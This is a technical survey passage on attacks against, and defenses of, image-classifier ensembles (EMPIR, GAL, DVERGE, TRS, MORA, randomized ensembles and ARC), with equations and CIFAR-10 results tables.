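*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) builds its ensemble from networks that store numbers with different precision. Researchers had observed that low-precision networks, whose numbers are heavily rounded, often resist attacks better than full-precision ones but are less accurate on clean images. EMPIR therefore takes a majority vote among one full-precision network, included to keep accuracy high, and two low-precision networks, included for robustness. The two low-precision networks add less than 25% to the memory and computation that the full-precision network needs alone.

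An ordinary network uses 32 bits for each number. To store a number $a$ between 0 and 1 in $k$ bits, EMPIR rounds it to one of $2^k$ evenly spaced levels:

$$q_k(a) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^k-1)\,a\big)}{2^k-1}.$$

With two bits, the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The same function rounds the activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) and the weights, which are first rescaled to the same range. For CIFAR-10, both low-precision members had 2-bit activations, but one had 4-bit weights and the other had 2-bit weights.

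Rounding activations to 2 bits can absorb a small change or enlarge it. A perturbation that moves an activation from 0.42 to 0.48 disappears, because both values round to 1/3. But if it moves the activation from 0.48 to 0.52, the rounded value jumps from 1/3 to 2/3, so a change of 0.04 becomes a change of 0.33. An attacker who can find activations near a threshold may be able to use rounding to enlarge a perturbation.

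Rounding the weights doesn't block gradients, because the weights are constant during an attack and the output still varies smoothly with the image. Rounding the activations does block them, so the attack needs BPDA, as it does for rounded pixel values. Tramèr and colleagues examined the code and found that Sen and colleagues had already used an approximation of this kind. The low-precision members therefore had usable gradients, and the original test must have been weak for another reason.

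The table gives the original CIFAR-10 results in percent. FGSM, BIM and PGD had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

| Attack | Full-precision network | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 72.6 |
| FGSM | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| BIM, 40 steps | 12.0 | 24.6 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 10.7 | 13.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 50 iterations | 13.4 | 48.5 |

Sen and colleagues emphasized the average over the four attacks, which rose by 15.2 percentage points. More than half of that gain came from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under PGD, the attack that hurt EMPIR most, the gain was less than 3 points.

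The figures also contain two of the usual warning signs. FGSM did more damage than BIM, even though BIM takes 40 steps within the same budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack failed on about half of the images, although Sen and colleagues list no limit on the size of its changes. Its fifty iterations were evidently too few. The attacks were weak even against the undefended network, whose accuracy should have fallen to almost zero at more than three times the usual budget.

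EMPIR also outperformed adversarial training with PGD, which had 8.5% accuracy under PGD, less than the undefended network. Sen and colleagues had trained that baseline with a perturbation budget of 0.3, which is common for MNIST but nearly ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about adversarial training.

The way they combined the members' gradients may have weakened the attack further. A majority vote has no useful gradient, so they averaged the gradients of only those members that had voted for the winning class. The average therefore changes abruptly whenever a member changes its vote. Once a member is fooled, its gradient drops out of the average, and later steps may move the image back to where that member classifies it correctly.

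Tramèr and colleagues began with the simplest alternative they could think of, which was to average the probabilities of all three members and run PGD on the result:

$$L(x,y) = -\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{3}\big(p^{(1)}_y(x)+p^{(2)}_y(x)+p^{(3)}_y(x)\big)\Big).$$

They knew that this loss was not consistent. Suppose two members give dog 0.6 and cat 0.4, while the third gives cat 1.0. The vote is dog, so the attack has already succeeded, but the average probability of cat is still 0.6. PGD may then waste steps on the third member. They planned to design a better loss if this one failed, but it reduced accuracy to 1.5% after 100 steps at a budget of 0.031. Sen and colleagues had measured 13.6% at the larger budget of 0.1.

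Tramèr and colleagues did not test the members separately, so they did not establish whether the low-precision networks were harder to fool than the full-precision one. But a majority vote of three is wrong only if at least two members are, so at least one of the two low-precision members was wrong on 98.5% of the images.

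## Training members so that attacks do not transfer, and the reweighting attack of 2022

ADP was meant to reduce transfer between members by making them favor different wrong classes. Three other training methods target transfer more directly. Gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalizes members whose loss gradients point the same way, DVERGE trains each member on images that fool the others, and TRS penalizes both similar gradients and steep loss surfaces. In 2022, an attack called MORA was tested against all three and left most of the ensembles with almost no accuracy at small perturbation budgets.

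### Gradient alignment

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, started from the finding that a network has many mutually orthogonal adversarial perturbations and shares some of them with other networks. They argued that an attack on an ensemble must use perturbations that several members share, so training should make the members share fewer. Counting orthogonal perturbations is too slow to do during training, so they used the angle between the members' loss gradients as a stand-in. If $g_a$ is the gradient of member $a$'s loss at an image, the cosine similarity of two members is

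$$\mathrm{CS}(g_a,g_b)=\frac{g_a^\top g_b}{\|g_a\|_2\,\|g_b\|_2}.$$

It is 1 for parallel gradients, 0 for perpendicular ones and $-1$ for opposite ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted to minimize the largest similarity between any two members. A maximum is awkward to minimize by gradient descent, so they used a smooth approximation and added it to the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} L_m(x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{GAL}, \qquad \mathrm{GAL}=\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\mathrm{CS}(g_a,g_b)\big).$$

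The approximation is loose because cosines only range from $-1$ to 1. With three members, one nearly parallel pair (cosine 0.9) and two perpendicular pairs give a GAL of 1.50, while three pairs at 0.3 give 1.40. Training can therefore leave one pair aligned with only a small increase in GAL.

They also had to replace the usual ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and so fills the gradients with zeros. The penalty is computed from products of gradient entries, so it has no effect where those entries are zero. They used a leaky ReLU instead, which has a small slope for negative inputs.

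Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed robustness only against transferred attacks. Their attacker trained an ordinary five-member ensemble on the same data with the same architecture, and ran five attacks on it. The table gives results for ensembles of small residual networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most.

| Training | Clean images (%) | Worst transferred attack, ε = 0.03 (%) | Worst transferred attack, ε = 0.09 (%) |
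|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| GAL | 84.0 | 50.0 | 11.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9 | 65.9 | 30.5 |
| Both | 84.7 | 71.3 | 46.3 |

GAL helped a great deal at the smaller budget, but ensemble adversarial training helped more and lost less accuracy on clean images. Combining the two worked best under attack. The attacker in these tests did not use GAL to train the surrogates, though anyone who knows the defense could do so.

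### Training members on each other's weaknesses

*DVERGE* starts from the idea that adversarial examples exploit faint class-predicting patterns in the data, called non-robust features. The method finds the patterns that one member relies on and trains the other members not to be misled by them:

1. Pick a training image $x$, say a cat, and an unrelated source image $x_s$ with label $y_s$, say a ship.
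2. Starting from the ship, use PGD to find an image within the budget that produces nearly the same activations as the cat in some layer $l$ of member $j$:

$$x'_j=\arg\min_{\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f_j^{\,l}(z)-f_j^{\,l}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

3. The result still looks like a ship, but member $j$ should classify it as a cat. Train all the other members to classify it as a ship.

Member $i$ thus minimizes $\sum_{j\neq i} L_i(x'_j,y_s)$. The original plan was to maximize each member's loss on the label "cat", but that loss has no upper limit, so training might diverge. The members start as ordinary trained networks and take turns updating, once each per batch. The layer $l$ changes at random each epoch.

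Adversarial training forces a network to give up non-robust features by training it on adversarial examples made against itself. A DVERGE member trains on examples made against the other members, so it can keep non-robust features as long as they differ from theirs. This preserves accuracy on clean images, which is 91% or more for DVERGE ensembles, compared with 77% to 79% for adversarially trained ensembles of the same small networks. DVERGE saves little computation, since it took 10.5 hours to train, compared with 11.5 hours for adversarial training and one hour for ordinary training.

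The transfer test in *DVERGE* is unusually strict. Each image has 30 adversarial versions, and it counts as correct only if the ensemble classifies all 30 correctly. The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Ensemble | Clean images | Transferred from ordinary surrogates, ε = 0.03 | Transferred from surrogates trained with the same method, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
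|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 members | 93.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GAL, 3 members | 88.3 | 39.8 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 91.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 37.4 | 2.2 |
| GAL, 8 members | 92.4 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 38.8 | 0.9 |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 56.5 | 10.7 |

An attacker who trained surrogates with the same method as the target ensemble cut DVERGE's accuracy by about half and GAL's by two thirds or more. Part of the protection therefore came from the surrogates being trained differently from the target.

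DVERGE nearly eliminated transfer between its three members. At a budget of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. GAL left two of its three members so similar that more than 80% of examples transferred between them, possibly because it only loosely approximates the maximum.

Yet at the same budget, a white-box attack reduced the three-member DVERGE ensemble's accuracy to 2.2%. The two results are compatible because the transfer test uses perturbations optimized against one member, while the white-box attacker optimizes against all three. DVERGE's inventors acknowledged its low white-box robustness and explained that the method makes the members' vulnerabilities different but does not remove them.

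### What differing gradients can buy

A small example shows how much protection to expect when members' gradients differ. Two linear members have weights $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0,1)$, and each is right when its score $w^\top x$ is positive. At the image $x=(1,1)$, both scores are 1. Adding $(-1,0)$ moves the image to the first member's decision boundary, a distance of 1 in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

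The average score is $(x_1+x_2)/2$. The shortest change that brings it to zero is $(-1,-1)$, with an ℓ2 length of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Its ℓ∞ length is still 1, because an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by the full budget at once. Having the two members use different pixels therefore does not improve robustness under the ℓ∞ norm.

Perpendicular weights can help under ℓ∞ if the members use the same pixels in conflicting ways. Suppose two members have weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and both have scores of 1. An attacker can fool either member by changing both pixels by 0.5. Their average has weights $(1,0)$, so the attacker must change the first pixel by 1, twice as much. The gradients of image classifiers usually spread over most pixels. If their entries are like independent random numbers, the ℓ∞ gain is also about $\sqrt2$ for two members and $\sqrt M$ for $M$ members.

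Eight perpendicular members increase the distance an attack must move an input by a factor of $\sqrt8$ over one member, which is a modest gain. Ordinary three-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 had only 1.1% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Multiplying that budget by $\sqrt8$ gives 0.028, still below the standard budget of 0.031.

Opposed gradients would work better in theory. The average of two linear members with opposite weights is constant, so no perturbation can change it, but it also can't distinguish one class from another. Opposition is also harder to arrange with more members, because the average cosine similarity over all pairs of gradients can't go below $-1/(M-1)$ for $M$ members, or $-0.25$ for five. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) criticizes GAL for not accounting for this limit and for not balancing the sizes of the members' gradients.

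Real networks fall short of what the linear calculation predicts because a gradient describes the loss only close to the image. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *TRS* that two decision boundaries can be arbitrarily close together and still run perpendicular to each other almost everywhere, as two interlocking zigzags would. The ImageNet networks from 2016 were a milder case, with nearly perpendicular gradients and nearly identical boundaries.

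They also trained an ensemble on CIFAR-10 with only a gradient-similarity penalty. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM at a budget of 0.02, but 0.0% under PGD at a budget of 0.01. The penalty had made the gradient at the original image a poor guide for FGSM, which takes a single step, but it did not affect PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step.

One confidently wrong member can also outweigh the others in an average. Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, prove that an averaged pair is correct wherever both members are correct. Where only one is correct, the other may be confident enough to decide the outcome, so the ensemble can be vulnerable even if no perturbation fools both. Their method therefore trains a member to be uncertain about any of another member's adversarial examples that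 it would misclassify, so that its mistakes have less effect on the average.

### Adding smoothness

TRS, short for "transferability reduced smooth" ensemble, tries to make the gradient at an image informative about the loss further away. A network is $\beta$-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of ℓ2 distance, so a linear loss has $\beta=0$. *TRS* proves a bound on how often one perturbation can make two such networks predict the same chosen wrong class:

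$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\le\frac{\xi_1+\xi_2}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the networks' average losses on clean images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either network has for the wrong class on a clean image, $B$ is the largest length of any loss gradient, $S$ is the largest cosine similarity between the two networks' loss gradients, and $\varepsilon$ is an ℓ2 budget. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

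The square root comes from the same geometry as the two-member example. If two unit vectors have a cosine of at most $S$, no perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can have a dot product greater than $\varepsilon\sqrt{(1+S)/2}$ with both. For perpendicular vectors the limit is $0.71\,\varepsilon$, so a perturbation must be 1.41 times as long to push both networks as far as the original could push one.

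As an invented example, let both average losses be 0.1, $\ell_{\min}=5$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, $B=2$ and $\beta=2$. The bound is 8.0% when the gradients are parallel and 7.2% when they are perpendicular. Halving $B$ while keeping the gradients parallel lowers the bound to 5.7%. Shortening the gradients can easily matter more than making them point in different directions, because the factor in large parentheses only falls from 2 to 1.71 when parallel gradients become perpendicular.

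The proof does not depend on which network the attacker used to make the perturbation, so the bound also covers a joint attack on both. But $B$, $S$ and $\beta$ are worst-case values over all inputs and are impractical to compute for a real network, so the bound guides the design but does not certify any particular ensemble.

For each pair of members $a$ and $b$, TRS adds this penalty to the training loss:

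$$\lambda_1\,\big|\mathrm{CS}(g_a,g_b)\big|+\lambda_2\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le r}\Big(\|\nabla L_a(\hat x)\|_2+\|\nabla L_b(\hat x)\|_2\Big).$$

Because of the absolute value, training aims for perpendicular gradients rather than opposite ones, which would make members contradict each other. For the maximum, TRS uses six steps of PGD to search for the point near the image where the gradients are longest, and training then shortens them. Shorter gradients make each member more robust by itself, since the loss can't rise as fast. This inner search is much like the one in adversarial training, and TRS took almost four times as long per epoch as DVERGE on CIFAR-10.

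*TRS* compares three-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 under transferred attacks and 50-step PGD with five random starts. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean images | Transferred, ε = 0.03 | White-box PGD, ε = 0.01 | White-box PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 91.6 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| GAL | 88.3 | 39.1 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| DVERGE | 91.9 | 49.8 | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| TRS | 86.7 | 65.8 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

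TRS had the highest accuracy under attack and the lowest on clean images. The TRS team, unlike the ADP team, checked that their attack ran for enough steps. Increasing PGD from 50 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget only from 50.5% to 50.2%.

Most of the white-box robustness came from the smoothness penalty. Adding the penalty on gradient similarity helped a little, but alone it gave no robustness to PGD. Under PGD with a budget of 0.02, accuracy was 0.0% after training with the similarity penalty alone, 13.8% with the smoothness penalty alone and 15.1% with both. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.15, the figures were 0.0%, 80.7% and 85.1%.

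### Why averaged gradients can mislead an attack

PGD is a weaker test of an ensemble than of a single network, partly because members that are already fooled keep influencing the direction of the search. The same problem probably weakened the averaged-gradient attack of Strauss and colleagues. With two classes, a member's cross-entropy loss rises at the rate $1-p$ as the true class's lead in logits shrinks, where $p$ is the true class's probability. The rate is 0.001 for a confidently correct member with $p=0.999$ and 0.99 for a fooled one with $p=0.01$. If an attacker averages the two losses, the fooled member has 990 times as much influence on the next step, assuming that both members' logits are equally sensitive to changes in the image.

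Using the ensemble's own loss reduces this imbalance but does not remove it. When the ensemble averages probabilities, each member's influence is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is about 0.001 for the confident member and 0.01 for the fooled one, so the fooled member still has ten times as much influence.

Suppose two members of an ensemble give the correct class a probability of 0.999 and a third, already fooled, gives it 0.01. The average is 0.67, so the ensemble is still right. Attacking the fooled member further can lower its probability by at most another 0.01. To change the ensemble's answer, the attacker must bring one of the other two below 0.49, but those two contribute little to the ensemble's gradient. Training for diversity makes the attacker's task harder, because steps along the fooled member's gradient make no progress against the others if their gradients are perpendicular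 to it, and undo progress if they are opposed.

Unlike the $\sqrt M$ gain, saturation does not move the nearest adversarial example farther away. Attacking the ensemble as one network does not distinguish the two effects.

### MORA

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) designed MORA (model-reweighing attack), which weights each member of the ensemble separately. At each step it gives the most weight to the members whose change would most affect the ensemble's answer, and none to members it has already fooled.

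Let $k_m$ be the true class's lead over its strongest rival in member $m$, and $k_E$ its lead in the ensemble's output. The weight is $\lambda_m=\partial k_E/\partial k_m$ while member $m$ is right, and zero once it is wrong. If the ensemble averages logits, all the members that are still right get equal weight. If it averages probabilities, then

$$\lambda_m=\frac{1}{\tau M}\,s_r\,(1+s_y-s_r), \qquad s=\mathrm{softmax}\big(z^{(m)}/\tau\big),$$

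where $r$ is the strongest rival of the true class $y$, and $\tau$ is a temperature that softens the probabilities. With $\tau=1$ and two classes, a member at $p=0.88$ gets 105 times the weight of one at 0.999, so the attack would nearly ignore confident members. With $\tau=5$, the value Yu and colleagues used, the ratio is only 1.5.

The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget.
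2. Compute every member's logits and the ensemble's output. Stop if the ensemble is already wrong.
3. Compute the weights, and take the sign of the gradient of

$$L\Big(\gamma\,N\big(\textstyle\sum_m\lambda_m z^{(m)}\big)+(1-\gamma)\,N(z^E),\;y\Big),$$

where $L$ is cross-entropy, $z^E$ is the ensemble's output and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the members and the ensemble. The function $N$ divides its input by the true class's current lead, so the loss doesn't saturate however confident the prediction is.

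4. Take a step with momentum and return to the budget if necessary. The step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks toward zero.
5. Repeat for 100 steps, and run the whole attack with five values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 1.

This takes up to 500 steps per image. A longer version adds 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes.

The main comparison was with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks:

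- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size, which shrinks when progress stalls.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss. It divides the true class's lead by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by ten has no effect.
- FAB looks for the smallest successful change. It repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves toward it while staying close to the original image.
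- Square Attack uses only the model's output scores. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss.

None of the four attacks treats the members of an ensemble separately. The DLR loss corrects for the overall scale of the output, but it can't correct the imbalance between members whose softmax functions have shrunk their gradients by different amounts.

Yu and colleagues attacked pretrained ADP, GAL and DVERGE ensembles. They had no pretrained TRS ensembles, so they trained their own with the official code. The table gives accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 for ensembles that average probabilities. The last two columns are for the longer version of MORA.

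| Ensemble | Clean images | PGD with momentum, ε = 0.01 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.01 | MORA, ε = 0.01 | MORA, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 92.9 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ADP, 8 members | 93.5 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| GAL, 3 members | 89.4 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GAL, 8 members | 92.5 | 53.4 | 37.5 | 27.4 | 3.0 |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 92.0 | 44.5 | 30.6 | 25.3 | 0.8 |
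| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.7 | 59.1 | 56.7 | 55.6 | 16.9 |
| TRS (retrained), 3 members | 70.0 | 14.0 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 0.2 |
| TRS (retrained), 8 members | 73.0 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 1.0 |

Yu and colleagues tested each of the four methods with three, five and eight members and with three ways of combining them, for 36 ensembles in all. At a budget of 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255, MORA left 27 of the 36 with 2% accuracy or less. They report the same pattern for CIFAR-100 at a budget of 0.01, but tested only one defense, a three-member ensemble that also trains for diverse gradients. MORA cut its accuracy to about 0.6% under all three combination rules, while AutoAttack had left it at 9.2% when the ensemble averaged its members' probabilities.

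MORA's advantage over AutoAttack almost disappeared when the ensembles averaged logits instead of probabilities. When the eight-member GAL ensemble averaged probabilities, its accuracy was 27.4% under MORA and 37.5% under AutoAttack. When it averaged logits, the figures were 30.7% and 30.9%. Averaging logits means the attacker no longer has to differentiate through each member's softmax, so this result supports the view that softmax saturation, and not only diverse gradients, had weakened AutoAttack.

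Yu and colleagues also added the parts of MORA one at a time. The table shows the accuracy in percent after each addition, at a budget of 0.01.

| Attack | GAL, 8 members, averaged probabilities | DVERGE, 3 members, averaged probabilities | DVERGE, 8 members, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, five random starts | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.3 |
| Momentum | 53.4 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| Stop at the first success | 50.5 | 40.2 | 51.7 |
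| Shrinking step size | 37.2 | 38.1 | 51.4 |
| Members' logits in the loss | 30.5 | 28.5 | 51.8 |
| Scaling by the lead | 29.7 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| Reweighting | 28.5 | 25.9 | 47.2 |
| Targeting each wrong class | 27.4 | 25.3 | 46.1 |

Reweighting lowered the accuracy of the two ensembles that average probabilities by less than 2 percentage points. Most of the drop in their accuracy came from better step sizes and from using the members' logits directly, much as in the 2020 attacks on ADP and output codes. Reweighting mattered more against majority voting, where it lowered accuracy by 7 points.

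MORA often succeeded while most members still classified the input correctly. Fooling three of eight members was usually enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two of eight when it averaged logits. A majority vote requires the attacker to fool at least half, yet it was the least robust rule for most of the ensembles. Perhaps this is because averaging lets a confidently correct member outweigh several narrowly fooled ones, whereas voting ignores confidence.

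### Which ensembles kept some robustness

The TRS results are hard to interpret. The retrained three-member ensemble classified 70.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 86.7% for the original, and its accuracy under PGD was 14.0%, compared with 50.5%. Training had evidently gone differently, so the retrained ensemble's 7.6% accuracy under MORA is weak evidence about the original. The TRS team had already run both APGD attacks on the original, and its accuracy under the stronger one averaged 48.8% at the same budget. *LOTOS* (2024), which proposes another training method for ensembles, still credits TRS with outperforming earlier methods, but the retrained versions did worse than DVERGE in every comparison that Yu and colleagues made.

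DVERGE with eight members was the clear exception to the near-total failures. At a budget of 0.02, its accuracy was 16.9% when it averaged probabilities and 23.3% when it averaged logits. Yu and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to DVERGE's training on adversarial examples, which resembles adversarial training even though the examples come from other members.

*DVERGE* supports that explanation with an experiment that trained three-member ensembles using distilled features from one fixed layer. Using late layers reduced transfer between members the most, but using early layers made each member more robust by itself. The early layers produced the more robust ensemble, with 39.3% white-box accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01 for the first block of layers and 31.0% for the last. If the main source of robustness were that members don't share weaknesses, the late layers should have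 produced the more robust ensemble.

Adding members also helped GAL, whose accuracy under MORA at a budget of 0.01 rose from 0.5% with three members to 27.4% with eight. An ordinary eight-member ensemble had only 2.8% under PGD, so diverse gradients probably do provide some real robustness at very small budgets. At 0.03, close to the standard budget, all 36 ensembles fell below 5%, while an ensemble of eight adversarially trained networks kept 48.9% under PGD in the DVERGE tests.

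*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) still presents GAL's hypothesis that aligned gradients enlarge the space of shared adversarial examples. It also describes newer methods. Some add adversarial training against publicly available models, while others save time by training on faster but weaker attacks and enforcing diversity in the members' internal representations. Training on weaker attacks carries a known risk, because earlier networks trained on single-step examples often learned to resist only single-step attacks.

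## Choosing one member at random, 2020 to 2023

All the ensembles that MORA attacked combine their members' outputs, so an attacker can treat each ensemble as one large network. A randomized ensemble instead draws one member at random for each query, with fixed probabilities $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M$, and returns that member's answer. This takes only as much computation as a single network. The attacker knows the members and the probabilities, but has to choose the perturbation before the draw.

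Since the same image can get different answers depending on which member is chosen, researchers measure expected accuracy, which scores each image by the probability of choosing a member that classifies it correctly. If a perturbation fools two of four equally likely members, the image scores 0.5. An averaged ensemble scores either 0 or 1 on each image, so its robust accuracy isn't directly comparable with these figures.

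### The game-theoretic argument

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) describe attack and defense as a game in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. The defender picks a classifier, the attacker picks a perturbation for every image, and whatever one side gains, the other loses. In a pure equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its choice. For two classes, they proved that no pure equilibrium exists if the attacker incurs a small penalty for each image changed, or for the size of the changes.

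To see why, suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs. The best attack moves cats near the boundary to the dog side and dogs near the boundary to the cat side. It leaves all other images alone, because changing them would incur a penalty without causing more errors. The strip just inside the cat side now contains only dogs, so the defender should relabel it "dog". The old attack is no longer the best one against this new classifier, so the attacker changes it again. Without the penalty, this cycle can stop, because the attacker can push every image toward the boundary and the defender may then have no reason to move the boundary.

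A second theorem uses the cycle to build a defense. Take any classifier $h_1$, find the best attack on it, and let $h_2$ be the best response to that attack. Attacks that work on one of the two tend to fail on the other, and Pinot and colleagues proved that a suitable random mixture does better than $h_1$ alone. The theorem gives no size for the improvement, and it assumes that the attacker makes no random choices. If the attacker's penalty for changing an image is $\lambda$, and the reward for causing an error is 1, the mixture must choose $h_1$ with a probability above both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. With a penalty of 0.01, it must use $h_1$ for more than 99% of queries. The theorem therefore offers little against the standard attacker, who faces no penalty for changes within the budget.

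The practical method, Boosted Adversarial Training, has three steps:

1. Train the first member with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Run PGD against it to perturb all the training images.
3. Train the second member in the normal way on those perturbed images.

In the main tests, the ensemble drew the first member 80% of the time and the second 20%. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, it had 55% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 40% and 26%. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

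The CIFAR-10 figure can't be the ensemble's true robust accuracy. An attacker can run PGD on the first member alone. If that member is as robust as the single network in the comparison, it keeps 42% accuracy. Even if the second member never made a mistake, the ensemble's expected accuracy would be $0.8 \times 42\% + 20\% = 53.6\%$. Pinot and colleagues used a weaker attack than this simple one, although they had designed theirs for the ensemble and followed the advice on EOT.

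### Why attacking the average fails

Their attack ran PGD on the expected loss, $\sum_m \alpha_m L_m$. With only two members, they could compute this sum exactly and avoid the sampling noise that had spoiled earlier tests of randomized defenses. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* had already warned in 2019 that an attack on the average of several classifiers may be arbitrarily ineffective. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed how this happens. For linear members, the gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the members' weight vectors. PGD therefore attacks a linear classifier with those summed weights, which may not resemble any member of the ensemble.

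Their proof uses two members with opposite weights. In one dimension, let the members' scores be

$$f_1(x) = 1 + x, \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - x,$$

where a positive score is correct, each member answers half the queries, and the attacker may change $x$ by up to 2. At $x=0$ both members are right with a score of 1. The two gradients have equal size and opposite sign, so the expected loss has zero gradient and PGD doesn't move. But a step of 1.5 to the right gives scores of 2.5 and $-0.5$, which fools the second member and halves the expected accuracy. The same step to the left fools the first.

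A random start would let PGD succeed here, because the gradients cancel exactly only at $x=0$, but it doesn't help in a slightly different example. Let the two members' scores be $x_1$ and $x_2$, start at $(1,1)$, and set an ℓ2 budget of 1.2. Lowering either score by 1.2 fools one member. Spending the same budget on lowering both scores equally leaves each at 0.15 and fools neither. Yet the expected cross-entropy loss is 0.62 after the equal step, which is the maximum over the whole budget, and only 0.56 after the step that fools one member. PGD can therefore solve its optimization problem perfectly and still make the ensemble look fully robust, however many steps or restarts it uses.

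### ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), which works through the members one at a time and checks the expected accuracy directly:

1. Order the members from the most to the least likely.
2. Approximate the next member by a linear function at the current image, and compute the direction and distance to its nearest decision boundary.
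3. Add enough of that direction to the current step to fool this member, if it is within reach, and rescale the step to a fixed length.
4. Keep the new step only if the expected accuracy does not rise.
5. After the last member, apply the step within the budget and start again from the new image. On CIFAR-10 they did this 20 times.

For linear members that all classify the original image correctly, ARC provably finds a perturbation that fools at least one member whenever such a perturbation exists, but it doesn't always find the best one. If the budget in the diagonal example rises to 1.5, moving along the diagonal fools both members, and PGD finds that perturbation. A single pass of ARC's linear version fools the first member, then moves so far toward fooling the second that the first classifies the image correctly again, which leaves an expected accuracy of one half. *Robust Attacks against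 Multiple Classifiers* proves that finding an optimal attack is NP-hard when the number of members grows with the dimension of the data, even for linear classifiers with two classes, so no efficient attack can be optimal in every case unless P = NP.

The table shows accuracies in percent for ensembles that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained with the 2020 method, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet). SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

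| Data | First member alone, PGD | First member alone, ARC | Ensemble, PGD on expected loss | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6 | 49.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 42.4 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 18.4 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 21.0 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

The reported gain disappeared. Adding a random start and ten restarts to PGD slightly raised the CIFAR-10 ensemble's accuracy, to 63.0%. This fits the diagonal example, since restarts select for a higher expected loss. Attacking only the first member worked better than PGD on the expected loss when the ensemble drew that member at least 80% of the time.

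Dbouk and Shanbhag concluded that the CIFAR-10 ensemble was about 5 percentage points less robust than its first member, but this compares the ensemble under ARC with the single network under PGD. When both are attacked with ARC, the ensemble is still less robust, by less than 2 points. The best policy they found was to use the first member every time. The second member had resisted most adversarial examples made for the first, but had 0% accuracy under attacks on itself. Its training never included examples made to attack it.

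### When a random choice helps

A year later Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when two members are better than one. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the members' adversarial risks, the shares of images on which an attacker can make each one fail. Let $r$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member, but never both with the same perturbation. Drawing each member half the time gives a risk of

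$$\eta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - r\big).$$

This risk is lower than either member's if and only if $r > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$. Otherwise, no random mixture has lower risk than the better member.

Even odds are best because of the images counted in $r$. On those images, the attacker targets the member more likely to be chosen, so the risk is the larger of the two probabilities, which is smallest when both are one half. On all other images, the risk is constant or linear in the probabilities. The graph of total risk against the first member's probability therefore consists of two straight segments that meet at one half, and its lowest point is there or at one of the ends.

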